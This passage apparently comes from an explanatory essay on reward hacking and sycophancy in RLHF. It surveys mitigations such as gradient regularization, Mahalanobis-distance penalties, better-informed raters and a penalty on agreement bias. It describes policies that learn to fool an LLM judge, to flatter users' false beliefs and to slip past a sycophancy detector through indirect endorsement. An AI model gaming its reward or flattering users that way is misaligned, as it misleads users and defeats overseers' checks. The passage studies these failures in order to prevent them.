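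Another idea is to penalize only suspicious movement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy causes a large change in reward, because these are more likely to be errors in the score. In a mathematics task with a language model as judge, this prevented the collapse that followed when a policy learned to fool the judge. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. A consistent human preference for flattery might produce such a region.

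Miao and colleagues instead penalize answers that are far from the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. Bastos and O'Hagan apply this distance to an emulator's prediction errors, but Miao and colleagues apply it to the answers themselves, which requires no new labels. In their tests, answers that exploited the reward model were far from the starting model's answers. But the method can also penalize good but unusual answers, and it may miss persuasive wrong answers that resemble the starting model's.

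**Better-informed raters.** Giving raters more time, tools or expertise changes the simulator, so this remedy fits the emulator reading if the network learns from the new judgments. If better conditions lowered the raters' judgment of C from 8 to 3, a policy optimized against a perfect emulator would choose A. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that extra time alone may not be enough, because the reading policy trained on untimed judgments still became more persuasive without becoming much more accurate.

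Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Developers could test this by having other people judge the same pairs of answers.

**Explicit models of rater error.** If the reward model is read as an inferred parameter, one can keep the old judgments and subtract the known error. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy above its level in the starting policy. The penalty is $\tau \log(m_1/m_0)$ when that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example, it is 0.5, exactly the raters' bias towards agreement, and it returns the policy's rate of agreement to 30%. Reducing the rate below that would take a larger penalty.

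This requires a detector that recognizes when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The detector could have an emulator gap of its own. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief too indirectly for the detector to catch.

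Subtracting the raters' error also leaves the network's error in place. In the example with three answers, subtracting the raters' 6-point error lowers C's original score from 6 to 0, but the policy still picks B because the network's score for B is still 7. The policy picks A only after the developers correct both errors.
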